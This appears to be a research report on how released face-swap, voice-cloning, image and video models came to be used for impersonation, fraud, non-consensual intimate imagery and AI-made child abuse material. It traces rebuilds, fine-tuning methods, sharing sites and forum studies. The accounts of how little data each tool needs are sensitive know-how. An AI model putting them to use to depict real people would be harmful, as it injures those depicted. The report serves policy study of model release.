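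It took six months for somebody to turn the InsightFace model into an easy-to-use program, and then less than three weeks for a copy of the model, a fork and an add-on to appear. In 2017 the step from code to easy-to-use program had taken only about three weeks. One likely reason is that the Reddit code went straight to a forum full of people who wanted to make face-swap videos, while InsightFace was mostly known to face-recognition researchers.

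Roop then spread faster than the older software had. It collected 6,742 forks in just under two years, or about 3,450 a year, compared with about 1,850 a year for faceswap. Forks are a poor measure of use, but a gap this large fits the idea that removing the training step brought in many new people.

### What InsightFace could take back

InsightFace had always set conditions on the use of its model. Its code was under the MIT licence, which allows any use, but its trained models were for non-commercial research only. Roop's developers told users that Roop's own licence did not cover the models. Making sexual images of a classmate isn't research, so the terms already excluded it, but InsightFace had no way of knowing who was doing it.

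InsightFace later stopped maintaining the open inswapper model and directed users to its own face-swap product, according to a notice that survives in a copy of its project page. Hugging Face disabled the unofficial copy of the model after a request from the original author, and its notice, *Access to this model has been disabled*, also cites the lack of a redistribution licence. RunDiffusion, a company that rents out computers for running image models, stopped supplying inswapper because of the licence, so customers must now bring their own copy. In 2026 the open terms still covered only non-commercial academic research, and InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI* offered businesses a paid licence.

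The developer of roop-unleashed added an alternative face-swap model on 30 December 2024, 25 months after the original release, then made InsightFace's model the default again the next day. By then, the fork's users had both the program and a working model.

The restrictions seem to have been mostly about money. A business that pays for a licence gets the same model, and a private user who makes abusive images would not ask for one. The restrictions did work on companies with a reputation to protect or a legal department, such as Hugging Face and RunDiffusion, which made the model somewhat harder to find.

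Licences made little difference to how the software spread. The listing for the first GitHub copy of the Reddit code shows no licence, so nobody had clear permission to reuse it, yet people forked it a thousand times. Faceswap and roop, which used the GPL, and inswapper, which came with a ban on commercial use, also spread widely. The GPL mainly influenced developers like those Widder and colleagues interviewed, who treated it as a reason they could not impose limits.

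Publishing the trained model mattered far more, because it gave every later developer the expensive part for free. InsightFace now calls inswapper the "de facto standard" for open-source face swapping. InsightFace also sells access to more accurate models, which it has kept closed.

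## Rebuilding from published research: voice cloning

Face swapping spread because people published working code and, later, a trained model. Google, Microsoft and Meta each developed voice-cloning systems but did not publish the code or trained models. They published papers explaining how the systems worked, and outsiders used these to build public versions.

### Google's paper and a student's rebuild

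Before 2018, imitating a new voice well often took tens of minutes of recordings. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a Google system that needed only about five seconds of audio and no transcript.

The system has three networks. An encoder turns the recording into an embedding of 256 numbers, much like the face embeddings in one-photo face swapping. It learns this by judging whether two recordings come from the same person. A synthesizer takes the embedding and text and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into sound. Only the embedding changes between people, so cloning a new voice requires no further training.

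Listeners rated how closely the clones resembled the real speakers. Clones of voices that were not in the training data scored 3.28 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for two real recordings of the same person. Jia and colleagues hoped the system could help people who had lost their voices, but also named impersonation without consent as a risk. They reported that the generated voices were easy to distinguish from real ones.

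Google released no code. Corentin Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège, rebuilt the system for his thesis, *Real-time Voice Cloning* (2019), where he wrote that he knew of no other public version as of May 2019. He had a prototype by February, about eight months after Google's paper, and defended the thesis in late June. The earliest dated update on his project page, *Real-Time Voice Cloning* (2019), is from 25 June, and by August the page offered trained models for download. Public code therefore followed Google's paper by about a year, and public weights by at most 14 months.

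Jemine wrote the encoder himself and adapted the other components from existing code. Google had described the main components in earlier papers, and other programmers had already published their own versions of the synthesizer and of a faster vocoder. The Google researchers also answered a question he sent them about a detail of the embeddings.

Jemine couldn't get Google's training data. Google's best encoder had been trained on 36 million voice-search clips from 18,000 people. Jia and colleagues had also tested encoders trained on public recordings, so their paper shows roughly how much the private data helped. On a five-point similarity scale, the clones scored 2.54 with public recordings of about 8,400 people and 3.03 with the private collection. Jemine was aiming for the version trained on public data. By keeping its data private, Google may have withheld about half a point of similarity,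 but the paper made most of the rest available to others.

The rebuild was also rougher than that comparison suggests. Jemine trained his encoder for one million steps, while Google trained its encoder for 50 million. His prototype could clone most voices but not some unusual ones, and it left background noise. He could not run a formal listening test, so nobody knows how close he came to Google's results.

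But Jemine's version was much easier for the public to use than a research paper. One of his aims was to let people clone voices on consumer hardware "with little data, time and effort". He built a graphical program, and the June update added experimental support for graphics cards with only about two gigabytes of memory. One student had written both the voice-cloning code and the easy-to-use program, whereas different people had written them for face swapping.

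### VALL-E and Voicebox

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which needed three seconds of speech to imitate a voice. It works somewhat like a language model. A codec, a program that compresses audio, turns the recording into a sequence of codes. VALL-E predicts the codes that should follow for a given text, and the codec turns these back into sound. Because the sequence starts with the target's voice, the continuation keeps that voice. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), listeners rated VALL-E's imitations of audiobook readers 4.38 out of 5 for similarity, against 4.5 for real recordings. The gap was wider for speakers with more varied accents, at 3.81 against 4.29.

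*VALL-E Family*, Microsoft's demonstration page for the project, recommends that any real-world version include a check that speakers approve the use of their voices and a detector for synthetic speech. Microsoft didn't offer a version to the public. When Barton (2023) asked on the company's help forum which subscription was needed, in *How do we gain access to VALL-E?*, a Microsoft moderator replied that there wasn't even a waiting list. Tom's Guide said in *Microsoft’s creepy new VALL-E AI can imitate anyone’s voice* that VALL-E would not be used in deepfakes "anytime soon" because Microsoft had no plans for a general release.

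Two months after VALL-E, Microsoft presented VALL-E X, which can make a cloned voice speak another language, according to Slator's *Microsoft VALL-E X Voice Replicator*. Microsoft kept this version's code and weights private too. On 14 August 2023, a team led by a programmer known as Plachtaa (2023) released the trained weights of a rebuild. The rebuild ran on a graphics card with six gigabytes of memory and came with a graphical interface. The project page invites users to clone "any person, character or even your own voice" and mentions no check that the speaker approves. The rebuild left out the safeguard Microsoft had recommended, and Microsoft had no way to require it.

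This rebuild took about five months, compared with a year or more for Google's system. One likely reason is that VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of public audiobook recordings and used an existing codec, so outsiders didn't face the data problem that had held Jemine back. Another is that someone else had already published training code for the original VALL-E. Plachtaa credits that code and saw no point in publishing more training code, because there was no difference between the two versions.

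Others then copied the rebuild. An undated listing, awesome.facts.dev's *VALL-E-X*, shows 767 forks of it, and PyPI's *VALL-E X* describes a version that another developer packaged so programmers could install it with one command.

Rebuilding VALL-E was still hard for most people. *VALL-E Revisited* (2024) describes an attempt with limited resources, almost two years after the original paper. The researchers had to adapt the design to smaller datasets, and they stress how difficult advanced speech systems are to implement. Withholding weights therefore stops many people from getting the model, but only until one capable team rebuilds it and publishes its own weights.

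Microsoft continued to withhold later versions. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports that listeners rated the new system's imitations of audiobook readers at least as highly as real recordings. Microsoft called it "purely a research project" with no plans for public access, though in 2025 the company released another speech model, VibeVoice, before withdrawing part of it. The VALL-E 2 paper also reports that 10,000 hours of training data worked about as well as 50,000 on audiobook speech, a useful result for anyone attempting a rebuild.

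Meta's Voicebox, announced in June 2023, had a less direct public successor. Meta withheld the model and code, citing the risk of misuse. Voicebox learned to fill in missing stretches of speech from the text and the surrounding audio. F5-TTS, which others released in October 2024, uses a similar method. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (Arata and Kurihara, 2026) describes F5-TTS as a refinement of another infilling system, so it is related to Voicebox but not a copy of it.

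| Withheld system | Announced | Public model | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's speaker transfer | June 2018 | Jemine's rebuild, with weights by August 2019 | At most 14 months |
| VALL-E X | March 2023 | Plachtaa's rebuild, August 2023 | 5 months |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | F5-TTS, a related design, October 2024 | 16 months |

These times show when a public alternative appeared, not when somebody first misused it, so they are not lags in the sense used for the other lineages. They also leave out withheld systems that nobody rebuilt, which makes rebuilding look faster and more certain than it is.

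### Tortoise and its missing training details

In 2022, James Betker, an independent programmer, released the weights of his voice-cloning system, Tortoise TTS, but not the details of how he had trained it. Tortoise worked better than he had expected, and he worried about misuse. He thought its main limits were that it was best at reading books aloud and had not learned from the voices of public figures. A larger model with more data could overcome both, so he withheld the training details while he waited for comments. He also published a classifier that could recognise Tortoise's output.

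By early 2023 other programmers had worked out how to fine-tune Tortoise on new voices despite the missing details. In May Betker published a paper about how he had built it. Later that year the company Coqui released XTTS, a system based on Tortoise, along with its weights. The second version supports 16 languages and needs about six seconds of speech to clone a voice. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) name Tortoise and Coqui's software as libraries that people often use to generate voices on their own machines, in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*.

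Betker's precaution was weaker than Google's. Jemine had only a description of Google's system and had to find out for himself whether his version worked, whereas people who wanted to extend Tortoise had a finished model that they could take apart and test against. Withholding the training method might still have made a larger successor harder to build, but it did not limit what people could do with the model they already had.

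### Communities that share voices

The systems described so far turn text into speech. Voice conversion instead takes a recording of one person speaking or singing and makes it sound like somebody else, while keeping the timing and expression. Two open projects, so-vits-svc and RVC (retrieval-based voice conversion), made this popular in 2023. A user collects recordings of the target, perhaps ten minutes for RVC, and trains a model of that voice. The user can then share the model as a file, and anyone who downloads it can use the voice without collecting recordings of the target or training a model.

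Much of the early interest was in songs with famous singers' voices. By June 2023, when the Recording Industry Association of America took action against a Discord server where people exchanged voice models for such songs, the server had well over 100,000 members. Membership doesn't measure how many voices were copied or how many recordings were abusive, and many members may have wanted only a novelty song. But it shows that a large community had become able to share the work of copying a voice, as MrDeepFakes users had done with ready-made face collections.

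### Misuse of commercial services

People have also misused closed services. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, opened a public test version in January 2023. By the end of the month, Vice reported that users of the message board 4chan were using it to make celebrities appear to read hateful messages. ElevenLabs responded by limiting voice cloning to paying customers, and said it could trace generated audio to the account that made it.

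On 21 January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the presidential primary two days later. The voice-security company Pindrop analysed the audio and concluded that it was probably made with ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. A magician told NBC News that he had made the recording in under 20 minutes for a political consultant, Steve Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission later fined Kramer $6 million.

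ElevenLabs could act against the user only after the calls had gone out. A service can also check for consent before it makes a clone, but many don't. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Four of them, including ElevenLabs, had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had agreed, and only required the customer to tick a box or make a similar declaration. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

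A company that keeps its model closed can therefore control cloning, but only if it puts safeguards in place. A service that only asks users to tick a box and offers a free trial may be more convenient for a scammer than a downloaded model that needs a graphics card and some technical skill.

### Why the source of a cloned voice is seldom known

The Biden call was unusual because journalists and investigators had a recording and a strong reason to find out who was behind the call. The victim of a phone scam often has only a memory of it. Even when there is a recording, the phone line has removed some of the detail a classifier could use, and Sharma and colleagues note that many detectors do poorly on recordings from outside the laboratory. Investigators may also not need to identify the software, since they can trace the money or the phone number instead.

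Sharma and colleagues combined 569 incidents from AI incident databases and two American government sources, the Federal Trade Commission and the Internet Crime Complaint Center, with 1,067 direct reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions. In one case, criminals imitated company executives to authorise transfers of more than $35 million. In another, a school's athletic director faked racist remarks by the principal. The researchers sorted the cases into 82 risks under six headings, such as privacy, cybersecurity and psychological harm. This classification helps in deciding whom to protect, but it is little help in deciding which models need controls.

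The cases in which someone identifies the tool are a skewed sample. A commercial service can check its records to confirm that it generated an audio clip, but an open model run on a home computer leaves no such records. Well-known incidents will therefore tend to involve companies such as ElevenLabs, even if most criminals use open models. However, the popularity of open tools is not evidence that criminals prefer them.

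The share of voice crime that involves open models is therefore unknown. Researchers have no collection of scam calls comparable to the forum images that Cui and colleagues analysed. Any claim about how much fraud would be prevented by withholding voice models is a guess, including the claim that it would prevent none.

### Two decisions in 2026

Developers still disagree about what to release. In April 2026 Arata and Kurihara described T5Gemma-TTS, a voice-cloning model for English, Chinese and Japanese whose weights anyone can download. They warn that people could use it for fraud, disinformation and impersonation, but they leave safeguards to those who build products with it, urging them to consider watermarks, consent checks and restrictions on use.

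One argument for the release is that people could already download several similar models. Arata and Kurihara compared T5Gemma-TTS with three public systems that clone a voice from three to six seconds of speech. T5Gemma-TTS produced the closest match in Japanese, but in English XTTS made fewer mistakes and sounded slightly more like the speaker. The release therefore probably added little risk for English speakers and somewhat more for Japanese speakers. Training took about two weeks on eight processors, so another reasonably well-funded team could have made something similar.

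PatientDesk AI, a company that sells speech software, withheld the weights of its Turkish system. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, explain that customers can reach the system only through the company's service and must state that they have the speaker's consent. The company keeps this statement with the cloned voice. It offers two kinds of clone with very different checks:

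| | Instant clone | Professional clone |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer supplies | 3 to 30 seconds of speech | 1 to 5 minutes of speech |
| How the system copies the voice | It follows the recording, without training | It trains an adapter for that voice |
| Similarity to the speaker (higher is closer) | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Proof of consent | The customer's statement | The statement, plus a live reading by the speaker |

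For the live reading, the speaker has 15 minutes to read out a random sentence. The system checks the words and compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. In a test with 13 people, it rejected 0.5% of genuine speakers and accepted 0.45% of pairings between different speakers. The test used natural voices, so it doesn't show how well the check would detect a synthetic one. PatientDesk blocks its own service from generating any sentence currently assigned to a speaker, but it can't impose that rule on other services.

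Instant clones need less audio and time than professional clones, but they have the weaker check. A fraudster who wants a short phone call may not need the closer match of a professional clone. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that only the customer's word protects people from misuse of instant clones, and that the system doesn't yet watermark its audio or have a special rule for public figures. They plan to add watermarks, and live checks for instant clones.

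Withholding Alania-2 also doesn't keep Turkish voice cloning out of public hands. About 90% of its training audio came from VoxCPM2, an openly released model that can already clone voices and speak Turkish. With its built-in voices, Alania-2 was about as intelligible as VoxCPM2, and its main advantage was that it was smaller and needed less computing power. Saygili and colleagues have also published their method and 3,411 hours of synthetic Turkish speech. They put the main training at around 210 processor-hours, or about nine days on a single high-end chip, compared with roughly 2,700 processor-hours for T5Gemma-TTS, although their figure excludes generating the data. Rebuilding Alania-2 would be much easier than Jemine's rebuild was in 2019.

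PatientDesk did release one speech model, Antalia-2 Mini, which reads Turkish text in a single artificial voice and can't clone voices. It sounds less natural than Alania-2 but made fewer word errors on a public test, 1.05% against 1.44%. People who only want a computer to read Turkish aloud can download it and run it themselves, and PatientDesk could provide it without publishing its cloning system.

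## Fine-tuning released weights: image and video generators

Outsiders had to rebuild a voice-cloning system like Google's from a paper, but they could start with a finished image generator. In August 2022, Stability AI, the start-up Runway and the university research group CompVis released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of models that generate images from written descriptions.

Stability AI attached a licence and a user agreement, ran a beta test, and included a filter for sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues judge that these precautions did little to prevent abuse. Nobody could enforce the terms against people who ran the model at home, the beta test reportedly didn't look for NCII, and users could switch the filter off. The developers had also trained the models on LAION-5B, which contained a lot of pornography, so the models could generate sexual images without fine-tuning.

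Abuse therefore didn't require a derivative. The first misuse was documented within days of the release, when TechCrunch reported that the message board 4chan, where the weights had leaked early, already had several threads of AI-made nude images of celebrities. Later derivatives mattered because they changed who could be depicted.

### How the set of targets grew

| Date | Step | What a user needed to depict a particular person |
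|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.x weights | A name the model already knew |
| 2022 | Graphical interfaces | The same, with less skill |
| September 2022 | DreamBooth | Three to five photographs |
| November 2022 | Civitai opens | Nothing, if somebody had already uploaded a model of that person |
| Around the start of 2023 | LoRA adapters | About 20 photographs |
| February 2025 | Wan 2.1, a video model | One photograph |

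An image generator learns what people look like from captioned pictures. A film star's name appears in thousands of captions, so typing it produces something like her face, but typing a schoolteacher's name produces a stranger's face. Early misuse of Stable Diffusion therefore mostly involved celebrities, and even their likenesses were often poor.

Graphical interfaces replaced typed commands with buttons and text boxes. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) names two that became popular, Stable-Diffusion-WebUI from 2022 and ComfyUI from 2023. These interfaces brought in more users, but they didn't add new faces to a model, so they didn't increase the number of targets by themselves. Once users could add faces themselves, having more users meant more potential targets, because each user knows different people.

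DreamBooth, a method for fine-tuning an image generator on three to five pictures of one subject, made that possible in September 2022. The model learns to connect a made-up word with the subject, and can then draw the subject in any scene a user describes. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a few pictures from a social media page or a school yearbook were now enough. DeepFaceLab users had needed about a thousand. DreamBooth also spread in both of the ways described so far. Google researchers had developed it on an image generator that Google kept closed, and other programmers applied the method from the paper to Stable Diffusion's public weights.

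DreamBooth changes the whole model, so each new person required another file of several gigabytes. LoRA adapters, which came to Stable Diffusion around the start of 2023, shrank this to a file that people could easily store and send. They didn't reduce the number of pictures needed for training. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that many makers of likeness adapters had used as few as 20 pictures, while some of the most popular adapters were trained on about 200. Training could take as little as 15 minutes on a good home computer.

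Civitai opened in November 2022 and let people share these files publicly. The first model tagged "Celebrity" appeared there the same month. Anyone who downloads a finished adapter no longer needs to collect pictures or do the training, but public sharing widened the set of targets less than DreamBooth had, because people who publish adapters mostly choose faces that strangers will recognise. Somebody who wants images of a colleague still has to train an adapter or find another method.

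In one such method, inpainting, a model redraws part of an existing picture and leaves the rest unchanged. This requires one photograph and no adapter. Later, video models could also generate video from a single photograph.

### Likeness models on Civitai

Hawkins and colleagues counted the models of real people that had accumulated by the end of 2024. They used Civitai's API to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. An initial check showed that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people. About 80% of the models were LoRA adapters. Uploads had risen to almost 2,400 a month by December 2024.

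Downloads were spread widely, with the hundred most popular models accounting for about 1.4 million, just under a tenth of the total. The average across all the models was about 430. Removing the best-known names would therefore have left most of the activity in place. Uploads were more concentrated. Only 2,804 accounts had published a "Celebrity" model, and about half of those had published just one, but one account had published 975. Users had tipped all these models a total of roughly $1,500, so tips can't have been much of a motive.

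Not everyone depicted was famous. More than a thousand models had tags suggesting the person was known from Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers.

For the second part of the study, Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. (Flux is an image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.) The researchers dropped models with few downloads, and on Civitai kept only LoRA adapters. They then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 models and labelled each one by hand.

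| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Likeness models, both sites | 810 (7.3%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Likeness models on Civitai | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Likeness models on Hugging Face | 11 (0.3%) | 186 (14.5%) |

The widely quoted finding that 96% of likeness models target women comes from these roughly 2,080 hand-labelled models, not from the full 34,439. The full set also skews toward women. Uploaders tagged 6,883 "Celebrity" models as female and 99 as male, and 97 of the 100 most downloaded models depicted individual women.

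Hawkins and colleagues conclude that Flux accelerated the making of likeness models. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux was released, and by December 2024 likenesses made up 44.3% of the new Flux adapters they examined on Civitai. The table's comparison with Stable Diffusion is less reliable evidence than the August jump because it depends on a search of titles. When Stable Diffusion was the only serious choice, uploaders had little reason to name it in a title, so the search probably missed most of the older likeness adapters. An earlier study had found over 100,000 Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai, of which this search kept about 7,100.

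None of these figures measures NCII. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and a likeness adapter can also make a harmless joke picture. Tags are a poor guide to intent here. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and fewer than 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual images of real people on the site without clearly banning models that could make them. An uploader could therefore keep a model online by advertising it with clothed pictures. Some descriptions were more open, including one that said the training pictures had been sexual. Fourteen of the hundred most popular models depicted performers in adult films. None of the Hugging Face or Civitai descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned the consent of the person depicted.

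Wagner and Cetinic studied Civitai over almost the same period but used a different marker, a flag that Civitai attaches to models of real people. They collected records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models, and found the flag on 33,804 adapters, about 15% of all adapters on the site. That total is close to the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found, so careless tagging is unlikely to explain either one.

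Wagner and Cetinic also tried to count the people the adapters depict. They first restored names that some uploaders had disguised by swapping letters for similar-looking numbers, then used software to pick out the names and a language model to guess each person's profession and country. They counted 16,078 different names, which shows that likeness adapters had spread far beyond a few stars. By the model's rough guesses, actors were the largest group among both men and women, and adult performers were second among women.

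Civitai as a whole became more sexual as it grew. In January 2023, 41% of new images were rated above the site's mildest level, and by December 2024, 80% were. Not all of these were pornographic, because the next level up includes revealing clothing and violence. Wagner and Cetinic also warn that automatic filters wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. Neither problem is likely to explain why the share nearly doubled, unless Civitai changed how it applied the ratings.

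Fine-tuning had also pushed popular models towards depicting women nude. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai with the single word "woman", then "man". The women were mostly nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models showed a milder version of this bias. A user who downloads a popular derivative may therefore get a model that tends to produce nudity even before they add anyone's likeness.

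Some of the inclination may come from the tools people use to train adapters. Every training picture needs a caption, and most people let a program write it. Wagner and Cetinic traced the captions of about 11,000 popular models to captioning programs. Over 70% of these models had captions typical of programs trained on an anime image board with a large sexual vocabulary. About half of the models whose captions they could read had at least one explicit tag. They argue that the captioning programs carry the image board's norms into models of all kinds. That is plausible for photographs of ordinary subjects, but many of the training pictures may have been explicit, in which case the programs described them correctly.

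People who couldn't or didn't want to train an adapter could pay someone else to do it. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examine Civitai's bounties, which let users post a request with a reward for others to compete or volunteer to fulfil. They call this system a formal marketplace and say comparable sites lacked one. By November 2024 Civitai had about three million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, so a request could reach many people with the necessary skills.

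A bounty lets the person who wants the images choose whose likeness to request. Without one, the uploader chooses, and has a reason to pick somebody famous. Ghosh and colleagues set out to measure which requests Civitai allowed, not what the requesters intended or did with the results, so their study is better evidence about the site's rules than about the number of people harmed. Civitai banned likeness models altogether in May 2025.

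### Wan and the move to video

In February 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released the weights of Wan 2.1, a model that makes short videos from a written description or a still picture. 404 Media reported within days that people were already using it to make pornography, about as fast as the first misuse of Stable Diffusion. This is only a rough measure of how quickly people used the model to make NCII, since a pornographic video need not depict a real person. But because the model can animate any photograph, people who use it to make pornography need little extra work to make NCII.

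Unlike in 2022, the communities, interfaces and model hosts already existed, so nobody had to build them for Wan. Users also no longer had to train anything to depict a private individual, because the model could keep the person's appearance from a single picture. Adapters were still useful for teaching the model sexual scenes, but the same adapter worked for every target.

Wan was also among the ten video models whose share ratios Kamachee and colleagues calculated, the comparison in which Mochi 1 scored so low. Besides searching for models on Civitai and an archive, they searched six Reddit forums, three of them sexual, and counted videos posted on Civitai. The results for Wan 2.x, which includes version 2.1 and its successors, were:

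| Where they searched | Share of non-sexual results | Share of sexual results | Share ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on six Reddit forums | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 |
| Models on Civitai and an archive | 41.2% | 62.0% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6% | 94.1% | 1.04 |

Wan's share of sexual results was higher than its share of non-sexual results in all three places. The ratio in the last row is low because almost everybody who posted videos made with one of these models on Civitai used Wan, whatever the videos showed. Wan accounted for 90.6% of the non-sexual videos there, so its ratio could be at most 100 ÷ 90.6, or about 1.10.

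Part of Wan's share of sexual content comes from its popularity as the leading open video model for all uses, which limits how much of that share can be blamed on its design. But the Reddit and model figures suggest that people also preferred it for sexual content specifically, even though Alibaba had reported filtering inappropriate material out of its training data.

The figures for other models are less consistent. Lightricks's LTX-Video had a ratio of 2.33 among models but only 0.04 on Reddit and 0.17 among videos. Its high ratio among models rests on small shares, 5.9% of sexual results against 2.5% of the rest, so a few enthusiastic uploaders could have produced it. Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion had the largest share of sexual results on Reddit, 45.5%, slightly ahead of Wan, but it had been available since 2023 and had much longer to accumulate mentions. Together, Wan and Stable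 Video Diffusion made up over 85% of the sexual results on Reddit and about 70% of those among models. This supports Kamachee and colleagues' main conclusion that a few models account for most of the activity.

### Forty-one days on 4chan

Counts of models and mentions don't show what people made. Cui and colleagues came closer in the forum study mentioned earlier. They collected 3,661 archived threads, covering 41 days in early 2026, from a 4chan board where users ask one another for sexual images.

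They sorted the files in stages. One program discarded images that weren't sexual, a second looked for wholly AI-made images among the rest, and a third looked for real photographs in which somebody had replaced the clothing. They handled the videos differently. After checking 200 at random and finding that over 98% were AI-made sexual content, they counted all the videos they could process. This gave 24,105 items:

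| Type | Items | Most common sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly synthetic images | 13,539 | Stable Diffusion family 42.4%, Flux 15.3% |
| Videos | 8,203 | Wan 66.5%, HunyuanVideo 7.3% |
| Photographs with altered clothing | 2,363 | Not attributed |

The Stable Diffusion family here includes SDXL, a larger version that Stability AI released in July 2023. Three and a half years after the first Stable Diffusion release, the family was still the leading source of synthetic images on the board. Its age may have helped, since people had had years to make adapters for it. Its lower memory requirements may have helped too, since SDXL runs on a graphics card with about 8 gigabytes of memory, while Wan 2.1 needs about 24. Most of the videos lasted five to eight seconds.

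People who were not celebrities appeared in 55.8% of all items, in 53.5% of images and in 60.3% of videos. The difference between images and videos fits how the tools developed. SDXL accounted for 36.4% of the synthetic images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people, probably because it depends on ready-made likeness adapters, most of which depict celebrities. Wan, which starts from a photograph and so does not favour famous targets, accounted for 61.0% of celebrity videos and 70.7% of the others.

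Cui and colleagues describe a shift from celebrities to ordinary people, but the 4.7% they compare their figure with comes from sites that favour celebrities, including MrDeepFakes, which allowed nobody else. The comparison shows that earlier studies missed a large group of victims, but not how quickly that group grew, and nobody has an earlier count from the same board, for example from 2021. The tools still make growth very likely, because abusers could rarely have found a thousand usable pictures of a classmate.

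The figure also depends on a classifier. Cui and colleagues had one language model decide whether each person was a celebrity and a second check the answer. The resulting labels matched human labels on 88 of 100 test images. If 12% of the labels in the full set were wrong and all the errors went one way, the true share of non-celebrities could be as low as about 44% or as high as about 68%. The second model was meant to catch ordinary people wrongly labelled as celebrities, so the remaining errors may more often be celebrities labelled as ordinary people, which would make the figure too high. Anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform counted as a celebrity, so the figure is too low for readers who consider minor influencers private people.

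The requests show demand more clearly. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 of them, about a fifth of all posts, and 74.8% asked for images of people who were not celebrities, including some requesters' friends or acquaintances. Face-matching software found a reply for only 22.6% of requests (25.2% for celebrities and 21.7% for others). The true rate is probably higher, because the software needs a clear view of the face, but many requesters apparently did not get what they asked for on the board.

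Cui and colleagues found that 61 users made 20.7% of the collection. Each posted under a consistent name and had contributed at least five items. Nine in ten posts were anonymous, so the count may miss other heavy contributors. Requests rose when the most productive of the 61 opened a new thread, and 17 of the group also taught others how to make images or recommended hardware.

These users also influenced who became a target. Some accepted only requests for people who were not celebrities, or only for women of a particular ethnicity. Others said they were more likely to choose requests that gave the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. The 55.8% therefore partly reflects the preferences of a few people with the right skills and hardware, as well as those of the larger number of requesters. The advertised rules also suggest that stopping a few dozen people could have noticeably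 reduced the board's output, at least until those they had taught took over.

### How much weight the attribution can bear

The shares for Stable Diffusion and Wan are the most direct evidence that released weights are used for this abuse. But they rely on a detector with the weaknesses described earlier, and they are easy to misread.

Stable Diffusion accounts for 42.4% of the synthetic images, or about 5,740 items, and Wan for 66.5% of the videos, or about 5,450. Together they account for 46% of the 24,105 items, and adding Flux and HunyuanVideo brings this to about 58%.

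A detector of this kind can also only name models it has learned to recognise. If a file comes from a new or obscure model, the detector can at best name a similar one. More than one model can also contribute to a file. A user might generate a picture with SDXL and animate it with Wan, and attributing the result to Wan would then be correct but incomplete.

Taking a majority over five frames helps with some errors in the video figures. If the detector named the wrong model for one frame in five, at random, three or more of the five frames would be wrong in only about 6% of videos. But frames from one clip look alike, so a mistake on the first is likely to recur on the others, and the true error rate would be closer to one in five.

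The more serious limit for questions about release is that a model's name doesn't show how the user accessed it. Customers can also use a recent version of Wan through an API, so a video correctly attributed to Wan could have been made without anyone downloading weights. Cui and colleagues treat the attributed models as open, which is reasonable given the adapters and guides for home use that circulated on the board, but the detector can't confirm it.

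The ranking is much more reliable than the percentages. If a quarter of the Wan labels were wrong, Wan would still have about half of the videos, and HunyuanVideo could not catch up even if nearly all the mislabeled videos were its own. The image models that users linked to give the same order, with SDXL as the base of 35.9% and Flux of 29.5%. A closed service could be the real leader only if both methods were wrong in the same way.

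### Child sexual abuse material

Researchers can't study CSAM the way they study adult material, because it is illegal to hold and people exchange it more secretly. Hawkins and colleagues found no public models meant for photorealistic images of minors, but Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. Wagner and Cetinic found terms for sexualised images of children in about 5.6% of the models with readable captions, though these terms come from drawn material and the models may have been trained on drawings.

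The best regular counts of AI-made CSAM come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation whose analysts find CSAM online, assess it against UK law and work to have it removed. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

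An earlier release, IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), gave almost the same increase as 26,362%, from 13 videos in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was small. Had analysts found 26 videos in 2024, the same total for 2025 would have been a rise of about 13,000%. The absolute number is more informative because it shows that AI-made videos went from a rarity to thousands in one year. IWF placed 65% of the AI-made videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos.

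Still images appear to have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos rose sharply. Subtracting the videos from the 2025 total leaves 4,586 still images. The 14% increase implies a 2024 total of about 7,040, nearly all of it still images. Offenders may have moved from still images to videos, or analysts may have found fewer of the places where people share still images.

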